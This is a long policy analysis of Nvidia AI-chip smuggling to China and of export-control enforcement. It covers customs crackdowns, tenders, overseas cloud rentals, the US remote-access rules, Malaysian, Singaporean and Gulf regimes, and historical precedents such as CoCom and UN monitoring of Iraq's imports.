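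The traders who spoke to The Standard gave other reasons. They said that supply dried up after American prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder in March, and they also cited strong Chinese demand for computing power and uncertainty about the H200. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) names a Chinese customs freeze alongside the American crackdown. By June, even servers with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, so the shortage extended to older chips. Import caps probably contributed to the rise, but these reports cannot separate their effect from that of American enforcement.

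The evidence that mandates lowered prices is weak. In July 2025, B200 servers cost about 50 per cent more in China than in the United States. That autumn, regulators told companies to stop ordering Nvidia chips and state-funded data centres to use domestic ones. Late that year, a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in the United States, according to The Standard. At 7 yuan to the dollar, that is a premium of only 14 per cent.

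An accepted mandate would produce a fall in the premium like this one, from 50 to 14 per cent. However, OODA Loop gives the American price as about $400,000. At that price the premium would be 43 per cent, and would hardly have fallen. The comparison is also between two different chips, and Nvidia's partners only began shipping the B300 in September 2025.

By November 2026, a B300 server cost five to six times as much in China as in the United States, even though officials were still pressing companies to buy domestic chips. That pressure may have kept the price from rising further, but many companies clearly still wanted Nvidia chips. Finviz cites reports that Chinese customers had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, when Nvidia had about 700,000 available. Beijing later considered admitting fewer than 200,000.

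To reduce smuggling, a mandate to buy domestic chips also has to cover the companies that buy smuggled ones. Notebookcheck reports that leading technology companies mostly avoid smuggled hardware because it would put their compliance programmes abroad at risk. Most of the demand comes from independent data-centre operators, smaller companies and organisations that Washington has already blacklisted. Requiring Alibaba to buy domestic chips may therefore lower the grey-market price less than requiring a state-funded data centre to do so.

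Large companies may still be indirect customers. The Standard describes companies that keep Nvidia hardware off their books for fear of American sanctions, and a rental market in which a B300 server costs up to 190,000 yuan a month. Bloomberg Government's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that the US suspects Alibaba was one of several end customers for the servers in the Super Micro case.

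### What Chinese customs officers look for

Before autumn 2025, Chinese customs did little to stop chip imports as long as the importer paid the duty, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. The newspaper reported in October 2025 that customs officers had spent the previous few weeks strictly checking semiconductor shipments at major ports. They first targeted the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, two chips that complied with American limits, to make sure companies followed regulators' instructions to stop ordering them.

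For a time, then, Chinese officers were looking hardest for chips that Washington allowed. One of the newspaper's sources said that they later extended the checks to all advanced semiconductors, partly to catch chips smuggled in breach of American controls. The campaign, which the customs authorities coordinated with the Cyberspace Administration of China, still aimed to reduce dependence on American technology. The wider checks gave Beijing and Washington a common interest in stopping smuggled Blackwell chips at the port, but not in finding out which American exporter had sold them.

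Some officers also looked for false declarations on past imports, and a case against Tower Research Capital, a New York trading firm, was part of this effort. According to Tom's Hardware's *New York firm faces China investigation over $17M advanced trading hardware smuggling*, officials were investigating whether processors and networking equipment that the firm had installed at the Shanghai Futures Exchange matched its customs declaration. The alleged offence was misdescribing the goods to Chinese customs, which would be illegal whether or not an American licence covered them.

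The earlier tolerance may help explain why, as Juniewicz found, China recorded far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded as exports to China. Importers had declared these servers to Chinese customs, so if some contained restricted chips, the smugglers had hidden the destination from the exporting side and then imported the servers openly.

The crackdown gives smugglers a reason to conceal the goods from Chinese customs as well. If they start declaring servers as something else, those shipments will no longer appear as servers in China's import statistics, and the gap will narrow even if just as many chips arrive. An analyst could easily mistake that for a decline in smuggling.

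Stricter checks also raise the smuggler's handling costs and the chance of interception, but they make the chips that get through more valuable. If the crackdown raised handling costs from 0.3 million to 1 million yuan and the price from 6 million to 8 million, the break-even interception rate would rise from 39 to 44 per cent. The crackdown would reduce smuggling only if it raised the actual chance of interception enough to outweigh the higher price.

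### Why breaking US law need not be an offence in China

Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), hardware reviewers at GamersNexus interviewed middlemen, users and repair shops there and concluded that "it's just a market". According to Notebookcheck, dealers advertised restricted chips on the social media platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu and let buyers test the hardware before collecting it. More than a year later, after the customs campaign, Ferreira found that people could still buy one in Shenzhen by asking the right person.

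American export law still applies to a chip after it goes abroad, but Chinese law does not require an American licence to sell it. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys a server for a declared local customer and secretly sends it to Shenzhen. The importer there describes it accurately, pays the duty and sells it to a private company. The Malaysian company has broken American law and perhaps its own country's permit rules. If China does not restrict the import, the importer may have broken no Chinese law. If the importer had described the server as used office equipment, Chinese customs could act, but only over the false description.

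The difference affects what evidence can be collected, because police generally need to suspect an offence under their own law before they can search premises or seize records. Governments also commonly refuse to help with a foreign criminal case unless the conduct would be a crime in both countries, a condition called dual criminality. If the Shenzhen dealer has committed no offence under Chinese law, Chinese police have no reason to collect the sales records that would identify the server's user.

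A false declaration would leave Chinese authorities with a file, perhaps including the importer's name, the shipping route and serial numbers. BIS could compare the serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records and find out where the diversion began. But China's Data Security Law would require official approval before anyone in the country gave the file to an American enforcement agency, and the Chinese government could punish the importer without telling the US government anything.

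Local law can give officials their own reason to trace chips, even when the suspected offence has nothing to do with export controls. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) describes how Singapore treated a suspected diversion as possible fraud. Singaporean minister K. Shanmugam said the servers had gone to Malaysia, but he did not know whether they had stayed there. Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States for information about the servers' final destination.

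Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 with illegally selling high-end AI servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that a senior Nvidia manager was the central figure in a scheme involving 130 B300 servers. At eight chips each, that is 1,040 chips.

Hong Kong has a more general offence of importing or exporting cargo that does not appear on the manifest, the list of goods aboard a vehicle or vessel. The maximum penalty is a fine of HK$2 million and seven years in prison, according to a July 2026 announcement about an ordinary smuggling case (Hong Kong Customs, 2026). The fine is about half the profit on one H200 server in the earlier example, so prison is the main deterrent. The offence would not cover a shipment that appeared on the manifest but lacked an American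 licence.

Without Chinese help, American investigators rely on people and documents within their reach. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that they arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. A scheme run entirely by people in Asia is harder to prosecute and probably harder to detect. Known cases may therefore not represent most smuggling, which adds to the uncertainty in Epoch AI's diversion estimate.

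China's tolerance of resale does help outsiders in one way, because dealers who fear no punishment talk to journalists and advertise their stock. Half of Epoch AI's estimate depends on such evidence. If Beijing made resale a crime, Chinese police would probably learn much more about the trade, but outsiders might learn less.

### What public tenders reveal

Chinese public bodies sometimes say in published documents that they want to buy restricted chips. A Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, reprinted in NDTV's *Explained* (2025), found dozens of universities and research institutes that had bought or sought H200s before Washington allowed their sale to China. A Chinese air force medical university asked for eight. A company owned by the government of Binhai county, in eastern China, wanted 384, and a data-centre project in the western city of Urumqi planned to use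 more than 8,000.

A tender proves only that somebody wanted to buy chips. An announcement of the winning supplier is better evidence because, according to *Tech war*, Chinese law requires the buyer to check first that the supplier can deliver. The delivery may still fail, or the supplier may substitute another chip. Of the Chinese documents described here, academic papers give the most direct evidence. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities reported using four H200s to train a model that detects AI-generated images. Their paper identifies who used the chips and for what, which a location check cannot do.

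The type of chip also affects what a purchase can prove. The United States did not allow H200 sales to China until December 2025, so an H200 in a Chinese laboratory before then had almost certainly arrived without an American licence. An A100 might have arrived lawfully before the controls of October 2022 and been resold since. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology, which does military research, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025. The purchase date does not show whether those chips entered China before the controls.

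C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million yuan, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Many were hidden inside large orders for other equipment, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales. Despite official pressure to buy domestic chips, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the electronics industry, awarded a contract for four Nvidia A100s for a communications platform.

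The examples that C4ADS lists include a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for which no supplier had yet won the contract, so not all of them are completed purchases. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply military-linked organisations on the Entity List, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

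Tenders are a poor guide to the scale of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 280,000 chips, 5,000 times the number C4ADS counted. Private companies do not have to publish tenders, and public buyers can leave out the chip model. When the New York Times reported on tenders linked to the Chinese military, an Nvidia spokesperson replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. That is a fair objection to using tenders to estimate China's total computing power, but who has the chips still matters, because a military laboratory can do useful work with eight of them.

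Beijing's buying rules may also make tenders less informative. A data centre that is allowed to install only domestic chips has good reason not to request Nvidia chips in a public document. If such requests disappear, buyers may have switched to Huawei, or they may be buying Nvidia chips through a private intermediary that publishes nothing.

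## Overseas data centres and the countries that host them

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without importing them by owning or renting servers in another country. The chips stay where the exporter sent them, so a location check correctly places them in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, for example, no matter who is using them. American rules about remote access and the host country's own laws determine whether anyone outside the data centre learns who the user is.

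### Owning chips abroad and renting them

The simplest arrangement is for a Chinese company to buy chips through a foreign subsidiary. BIS largely closed that route for the best chips in October 2023, when it extended its licence requirement to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance therefore needs a licence to buy a Blackwell chip, which BIS refuses by default.

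Renting the chips was much easier. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips and let ByteDance's engineers log in from Beijing. No goods crossed a border when the engineers logged in. Cloud companies had relied for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power does not count as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

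The two rules together gave Chinese companies a reason to rent chips bought by another company. The export record for a rented chip accurately lists a Malaysian buyer and a Malaysian address. A tenant that leases a whole installation for several years controls it almost as fully as an owner would, but is named only in the lease.

### How Beijing's import limits add to the demand

In August 2026, Chinese regulators told companies to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). If a company had the full American allowance of 100,000 chips and had received 10,000 on the mainland, it would have 90,000 left to place elsewhere.

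In practice, "elsewhere" means Hong Kong, which The Jerusalem Post describes as short of power and suitable data centres. The licences are for use in China, so moving the chips to Malaysia would require new permission from BIS. It is easier for a company in this position to rent chips that someone else has already installed in Malaysia.

American records would then list up to 90,000 chips as exported to China when nobody there was using them, and would attribute the chips this company did use to a Malaysian cloud provider. The second error also affects estimates of China's total computing power. If Chinese companies rented the equivalent of 400,000 H100s abroad (an illustrative figure), ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for China itself would leave out 18 per cent of the computing power available to them.

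Beijing's limits account for an uncertain share of the offshore demand. The American ban on Blackwell sales to China probably matters more, since renting abroad is the only lawful way for a Chinese company to use those chips. Still, a company that could install all its licensed H200s in Shanghai would need to rent less computing power abroad.

### American law on remote access

Congress began to address renting before BIS did. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, with only Republicans opposed (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026). The bill would let BIS apply export controls to remote use of American technology if officials found the use could seriously endanger US security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. It would not itself ban any rental.

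BIS lacked clear authority over ordinary commercial rentals of advanced chips, but it already had some power over remote access. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it could restrict cloud access as a condition of a chip's export licence. It could also require licences of Americans who knowingly help companies from embargoed countries to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Senate sponsors therefore slightly overstated the gap when they argued that BIS needed the bill because it had "no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on advanced chips remotely (Senator McCormick's office, December 2025).

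IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version of the bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. If the law covered only server rental, for example, a provider might offer to run the customer's training job itself and describe that as a different service. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the bill was still moving through Congress in late July.

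On 16 November, BIS announced an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November, before the agency had dealt with public comments. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), an overseas data centre now needs an American licence if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

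The limit of 12,000,000 points appears to use the same performance score that BIS uses for export licences. A B200 scores about 36,000, so the limit would equal about 333 chips, which fit in 42 eight-chip servers. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit would equal about 760 chips. A Chinese university department could rent what it needs within that limit, but a company training a leading model would have to spread the work over several providers.

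The rule probably rests on BIS's power over the chips themselves, since it applies to the data centres that receive them. This gives BIS strong leverage over a provider that wants more chips and less over one that already has all it needs, though BIS can still fine foreign companies or put them on the Entity List.

Congress may now settle the question of authority. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three chip bills that leaders had agreed to put in the annual defence bill, would also target Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors the Senate's Remote Access Security Act, supports that provision. The provision was not yet law on 5 December 2026, so the November rule was the main restriction in force.

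A separate proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the bill in June. A large American provider might use this channel, but a small Malaysian provider whose main tenant is Chinese has little reason to report anything.

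### What Nvidia asks of cloud companies

Nvidia had started to limit Chinese rentals before the rule appeared. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese business. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the quota as a share of revenue.

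The quota was far looser than the limit BIS announced a week later. A provider with 10,000 B200s that charged everyone the same price could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under the quota. Those chips have a combined score of about 176 million, nearly 15 times the BIS limit.

Sellers became stricter after the rule. By 26 November, some had told neoclouds that they would not supply any chips if any capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia also began to require a list of each neocloud's customers and the capacity each one needed before it allocated chips, according to a report from The Information relayed by Faisal, who notes that Nvidia has not published the requirements and declined to comment. In Southeast Asia, cloud companies must join Nvidia's monitoring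 programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Nvidia can learn much more about users from a customer list than from a timed signal. But the neocloud writes the list, and a complete ban on Chinese tenants gives it a reason to hide them. Under the 51 per cent quota, a provider with a few Chinese customers could declare them and stay within the limit. If it can lose its supply of chips over a single Chinese tenant, it may prefer to record that tenant as a company in Singapore.

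### One lease in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company has 1,500 B200s in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. It leases all of them to a Singapore-registered company whose parent is in Beijing. Engineers in Beijing use the chips through the Singapore company's network.

| Question | Record that would settle it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Signed replies to timed signals, or a count of serial numbers | Nvidia or another landmark operator; the cloud company |
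| Who controls them? | The lease, together with the tenant's ownership records | The cloud company; the tenant; the Singapore authorities |
| What do they compute? | The training code, data and finished model | The tenant and its parent in Beijing |

Location is the easiest thing to verify. A quick reply to a landmark server in Singapore proves that a chip is far from China. The same reply may not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is just across a narrow strait from Singapore. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, and a circle of that radius around Johor Bahru includes most of Singapore. An inventory at the data centre would establish which country the chip is in.

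The user is harder to identify. The lease names the Singapore company, and Singapore's public company register lists its shareholders. If the shareholder is a holding company in the Cayman Islands, an auditor may be unable to find out who owns it. Singapore also requires most companies to record who ultimately controls them, but only the authorities can see those records. An American auditor would therefore need Singapore's help to check a tenant in Malaysia. Login records could help, but if everyone connects through the Singapore office, the cloud company sees only Singaporean IP addresses.

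For use, the cloud company can at least calculate how much computing the tenant received. A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If 1,500 of them run for 90 days at 40 per cent of that speed, they complete

1,500 × 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

That total is just above the 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations of training above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The total would be the same whether the tenant had trained a large model or spent the three months answering customers' questions with an existing one. The tenant owns the files that would show which it did, and any that its parent stores in Beijing are subject to China's restrictions on giving data to foreign law enforcement.

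The 1,500 chips have a combined score of 54 million, 4.5 times the BIS limit, so the lease would now need an American licence if the cloud company knew who the parent was. The Beijing company could try to avoid the licence requirement by renting 300 chips from each of five providers. Each provider would supply chips scoring 10.8 million in total and could truthfully report being below the limit. Only someone who saw all five customer lists and recognised that the customers shared a parent would find the total. Nvidia may be better placed to do that than any government.

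### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced on 14 July 2025 that anyone who exports, tranships or sends in transit a high-performance AI chip of US origin needs a Strategic Trade Permit. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. Exporters must give at least 30 days' notice if they know or have reason to suspect that the goods will be misused. The ministry said the measure was meant to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

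Under the rule, the Malaysian authorities learn who wants to send chips out of the country, and where to, before the chips leave. BIS learns this only if Malaysia passes it on. Because shipping a server to Shenzhen without a permit is now an offence under Malaysian law as well as American law, Malaysian police have grounds to search a warehouse and can more easily help an American investigation.

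Permit records would also help with comparisons like Juniewicz's of Chinese and Malaysian customs figures. If Chinese customs recorded large imports of AI servers from Malaysia in a month when the ministry had issued no permits, honest differences in how the two customs offices classify goods would be a less convincing explanation for a mismatch in their figures.

The rule does not cover the Johor lease. The chips were imported and have not left Malaysia, so no one needed a permit, and the ministry has no reason under this rule to ask who is renting them. The owner would need a permit to move some of them across the strait to Singapore, but a timed signal might not detect such a short move.

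Malaysia has mixed incentives to enforce the rule. Its data-centre industry depends on American chips and could lose access to them if the country gained a reputation for diversion. But China is Malaysia's largest trading partner, and Chinese tenants help fill its data centres. The US government may also have weakened Malaysia's incentive to enforce the rule. Sixteen months after Malaysia adopted the permit, BIS's remote-access rule limited how much computing power overseas data centres, including Malaysian ones, could supply to Chinese companies without an American licence. Martin reports that Nvidia will apply the remote-access rules to its servers worldwide, so a Malaysian provider faces much the same conditions whether or not its own government is strict. Malaysia would have more to gain from enforcement if BIS granted licences faster to buyers in countries that shared permit records.

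### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore has instead used its ordinary criminal law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national, all men, with fraud by false representation, alleging that they misled server suppliers about who would finally receive the equipment. Prosecutors later told the court that the case involved transactions worth about $390 million. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

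Singapore's government has said that the country has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies there to take account of those that apply to them. Prosecuting fraud does not require Singapore to enforce those controls, because the offence is lying to a supplier, whether the lie concerned an American export rule or something else.

A fraud investigation can produce detailed evidence about users, because police can seize contracts, emails and bank records, some of which may become public at a trial. However, police obtain these records only after they suspect a crime, and only about the companies involved. A fraud prosecution also requires a false statement. If a reseller and its supplier both know that the servers are going to China, the supplier is not a victim of fraud. A Singaporean provider that openly rents chips to a Chinese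 company has not deceived anyone either.

Singapore has good reason to pursue the clearest cases. Its economy depends on foreign companies trusting its courts and paperwork, and many sales of Nvidia chips are booked by companies there even when the chips go elsewhere. Ministers said in February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, far less than the share billed to customers there. But Singapore also hosts the regional offices of many Chinese companies and avoids choosing between Washington and Beijing. It is much more likely to prosecute someone for a false end-user statement than to collect the names of every provider's Chinese tenants for BIS.

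### Assurance terms in the Gulf

Gulf chip deals have included conditions on users from an early stage. BIS has required licences for advanced AI chips sent to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia since 2023, so buyers there have had to negotiate with Washington. The main Emirati buyer is G42, an AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the deal was accompanied by a binding agreement between the companies, developed with the US and Emirati governments, on how G42 would secure the technology.

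The terms became broader as the sales grew. In May 2025 the two governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE committed to align its national security rules more closely with American ones, including protections against diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

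G42 has also announced an Assurance Compute Framework, intended for countries in Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. Avellar and Grunewald say the framework is still under development and aims to make the end use of computing power transparent. If it works as intended, it would show what customers do with chips that have not moved, which the Malaysian permit and Singapore's fraud law largely do not cover.

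The value of G42's records to an outsider depends on who receives them. G42 runs the data centres and would have the allocation logs and customer contracts, so an American official who relied on its reports would be trusting the company under inspection. An independent auditor with access to those logs could check whether G42 had left out a customer. The Emirati government could check too, but its closeness to G42 makes it a less convincing auditor, particularly if the missing customer were one of its own agencies.

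The UAE has a strong reason to cooperate. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, 35,000 chips use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the campus's planned 5 gigawatts. G42 would therefore need many more licences to fill the campus, and a serious breach could put all of them at risk. This gives Abu Dhabi more to lose from hiding a Chinese tenant than does a Johor provider that already has its chips. The incentive will weaken as the campus fills up, or if another supplier can offer comparable chips, so Washington has the most influence over the reporting terms while G42 is still waiting for deliveries.

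## What earlier dual-use regimes required of importing states

Governments have asked importing states to vouch for dual-use goods since the early 1950s. Four regimes are documented well enough to compare: CoCom, the Western group that restricted trade with communist countries during the Cold War; the United Nations' monitoring of Iraq's imports after the 1991 Gulf War; international nuclear safeguards; and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In each, importing governments supplied evidence that exporters could not have collected alone. The importing governments did so either because they wanted something in return or because they had little choice.

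### CoCom's import certificates

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee, began work in January 1950 with the United States and six western European countries. Japan and most other American allies in Europe soon joined. Members agreed on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China, and each licensed its own exports. This left a gap in the controls, because a French company could lawfully buy American copper and resell it to Poland.

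Two documents were meant to close the gap, the import certificate and the delivery verification. The CFEP Drafting Group's *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955), a staff study for a US government policy review, describes how the importer's government vouched for a shipment before and after it moved:

1. The importer promised its own government not to re-export or divert the goods without permission, and the government issued an import certificate.
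2. The importer sent the certificate to the exporter, who attached it to the application for an export licence.
3. The exporting government compared the certificate with a copy it had received directly from the importing government, and decided whether to grant the licence.
4. When the goods arrived, the importing country issued a delivery verification, certifying that they had come under its own export controls.
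5. The exporting government matched the verification to the certificate. If none came, it could ask where the goods were.

The direct copy in step 3 was a later addition, and the study credits it and other improvements with almost eliminating forged certificates.

Controls on the goods after delivery depended on the importing country. The current American version of the procedure for weapons, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), includes an assurance that nobody will re-export the goods "except in accordance with export control regulations of the importing country". If those regulations are weak, the goods can be re-exported without breaking the assurance. The importer also makes its promise to its own government, which can release the importer from it. A Chinese company that gave such a promise for its H200s could sell them to a military laboratory if Beijing approved.

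CoCom's members cooperated mainly because they shared the aim and needed American help. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to cut off aid to countries that did not cooperate, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government. The United States never carried out the threat. By July 1955 the president had decided eight times to continue aid despite prohibited shipments totalling $17.6 million. The drafting group worried that by policing other countries' trade on its own, the United States might "wear out our welcome". Some governments saw American investigations on their territory as violations of their sovereignty or even commercial espionage, and resented penalties on companies that had broken no local law.

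### How goods got past the certificates

The largest known loss was in 1951, when about 80,000 tons of embargoed copper reached the Soviet bloc, according to a study the drafting group cites. This may be weak evidence of how well the certificates worked, because much of the copper could have moved before governments were using them properly. The group dates the certificates to early 1951, but a CoCom chairman later gave 1952.

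Better evidence comes from CoCom's *A Meeting of the Sub-Committee on Export Controls 18th-20th November 1958* (1959), a secret record of officials discussing what had gone wrong. Some problems were clerical. Certificates used the wording of CoCom's embargo lists to describe goods, but customs officers used the wording of the customs tariff in delivery verifications, so it was hard to tell whether the two documents referred to the same goods.

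The German delegate described a more deliberate trick, in which an importer obtained a certificate for a genuine purchase, then used it for a second purchase of the same goods, in the same quantity and from the same country, for a forbidden destination. No delivery verification would arrive, but the goods would be gone by the time anyone noticed. The trick seems to have been rare between members. French officials had made widespread spot checks and found no certificate without a matching import, and an American check found one possible irregularity.

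Countries outside the group caused more trouble. The officials discussed a Dutch company that was still shipping borax, a boron mineral on the embargo list, to the Soviet bloc in July 1958, after Washington had suspended the company's export privileges. The Dutch authorities could not block the payments because the company had arranged them outside the Netherlands. The chairman concluded that nobody could have stopped the diversion without help from Argentina, where the borax apparently came from.

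Transit was another weakness. From January 1955, members required goods crossing their territory on the way to the bloc to carry a certificate from the country of origin approving the destination. In one case, borax left West Germany by rail, entered Switzerland, and came back through West Germany on its way to East Germany. Because the borax stayed in a sealed wagon, the trip counted as unbroken transit under the rules, and nobody asked for a certificate. West German officials could have stopped the borax only if they had recognised it as a German export.

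Several of the delegates' observations apply equally to chips. Italy had compared its records of strategic exports to Sweden with Sweden's records of imports from Italy, found that they disagreed, and changed its licensing procedure. Juniewicz used the same method on Chinese and Malaysian server statistics almost seventy years later. In a case involving tantalum and molybdenum, the German delegate warned that proof of arrival did not mean that the buyer's country would consume the goods. Verifying a chip's location likewise does not verify how it is used.

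In CoCom's most famous failure, Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for ship propellers in 1981, which helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The sale did not involve an import certificate. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* records that the Japanese trade ministry was told the machines were a simpler, permitted model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. They went to the city's Baltic shipyard. The Soviet Union was both the importing state and the customer, so it had no reason to reveal the false description.

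### A certificate from Yugoslavia

CoCom designed its certificates for allies, but the United States also obtained them from Yugoslavia, a communist country outside the Soviet bloc. CoCom's *Memorandum from the United States Delegation on Yugoslav Trade Controls and Documentation* (1960) describes the negotiations, which began after two shipments of American borax for Yugoslavia appeared to have gone on to the bloc in late 1957.

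The existing Yugoslav certificate stated that the goods would "not be reexported without end-use certificate", so an importer could re-export them by obtaining another certificate. The Yugoslavs agreed to delete the last three words. They also agreed to verify deliveries on request and, when the Americans asked, to have their Chamber of Foreign Commerce check goods at the user's premises. But they refused to send duplicate certificates to Washington, arguing that forgers would find their watermarked paper hard to copy.

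The United States had leverage because Yugoslavia wanted the goods. It had held back some consignments until it received assurances that Yugoslavia would not reship them, and it then made the documents a condition of licensing strategic goods. It reported no known diversions after Yugoslavia revised its procedures in the summer of 1959, but US officials said that about half a year's experience was too little to judge whether the system was secure.

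Yugoslavia is a closer precedent for China than any CoCom member is, because it bargained over each document and kept control of the physical checks, as China did with supercomputer visits in 1998. But Yugoslavia had no plan to replace American borax.

The certificates remained in use after CoCom dissolved in 1994. Singapore has issued them since 1955, according to Singapore Customs' *Import and Export of Goods Covered under Import Certificate and Delivery Verification*, and issues them even for goods that its own strategic trade law does not control. According to Singapore Customs' *Import Certification and Delivery Verification*, an applicant has to name the end user and state whether the goods will be used in Singapore or re-exported. Singapore verifies delivery only if the exporting country requires it.

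### Iraq's imports and Resolution 1051

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq would still need pumps, machine tools and chemicals for civilian industry, but it could use many of them to rebuild the weapons. The Council's *Resolution 1051 (1996)* therefore set up a mechanism for monitoring Iraq's imports of these dual-use goods. Eitel (1995) had sent the Council the detailed plan in *Letter dated 7 December 1995*.

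Iraq and the supplier's government each had to notify the United Nations before a shipment left. Each notice listed the supplier, the item, the user or recipient and the expected date. A joint unit of the UN's weapons inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave the deal a unique number. Iraq had to pass this number on to the supplier so that officials could match the two notices even if they described the item differently, which CoCom's officials had struggled to do.

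Inspectors could then tag the equipment as it entered Iraq and look for it later at the declared site. Copies of the shipping documents had to travel with each item from the border to its user. If Iraq imported more of an item than its civilian industry needed, the joint unit could tell Iraq to stop and then advise every other country not to sell Iraq any more of it.

Inspectors could also learn from a missing notice. If the supplier's government reported a sale and Iraq did not, Iraq was probably hiding something. If only Iraq reported it, the supplier's country had a problem with its own controls. If neither reported it, the inspectors had to find the goods themselves, and the plan let them search any border post or other site in Iraq without warning. If they found an item that Iraq should have reported, there was a "strong presumption" that Iraq wanted it for a forbidden purpose, and the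 United Nations could have it destroyed.

The plan also covered goods whose destination changed to Iraq while they were in a transit country or a bonded warehouse. The government of the country where the goods were had to tell the joint unit once it learned of the change. CoCom's sealed railway wagon had exposed a similar gap, as have shell companies that import AI servers into Southeast Asia and relabel them.

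The Council imposed this system on Iraq under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it create binding obligations and authorise sanctions or force. Trade sanctions had been in place since 1990, and under Eitel's plan the mechanism had to be running before the Council relaxed them on dual-use goods. Iraq still resisted. UNSCOM, the first UN inspectorate, reported that Iraq did not acknowledge its monitoring obligations until 26 November 1993 (UNSCOM 1994) and admitted in August 1995 that it had withheld important information from the start (UNSCOM 1996). In June 1996, less than three months after the Council approved the mechanism, Iraq kept inspectors out of sites where they suspected evidence was hidden (UNSCOM, *Chronology of Main Events*).

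UNMOVIC (2006), the inspectorate that succeeded UNSCOM, considered the import monitoring effective and said it gave "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq had not diverted dual-use goods to forbidden programmes. The inspectorate was judging its own methods, but American searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, which is consistent with its conclusion.

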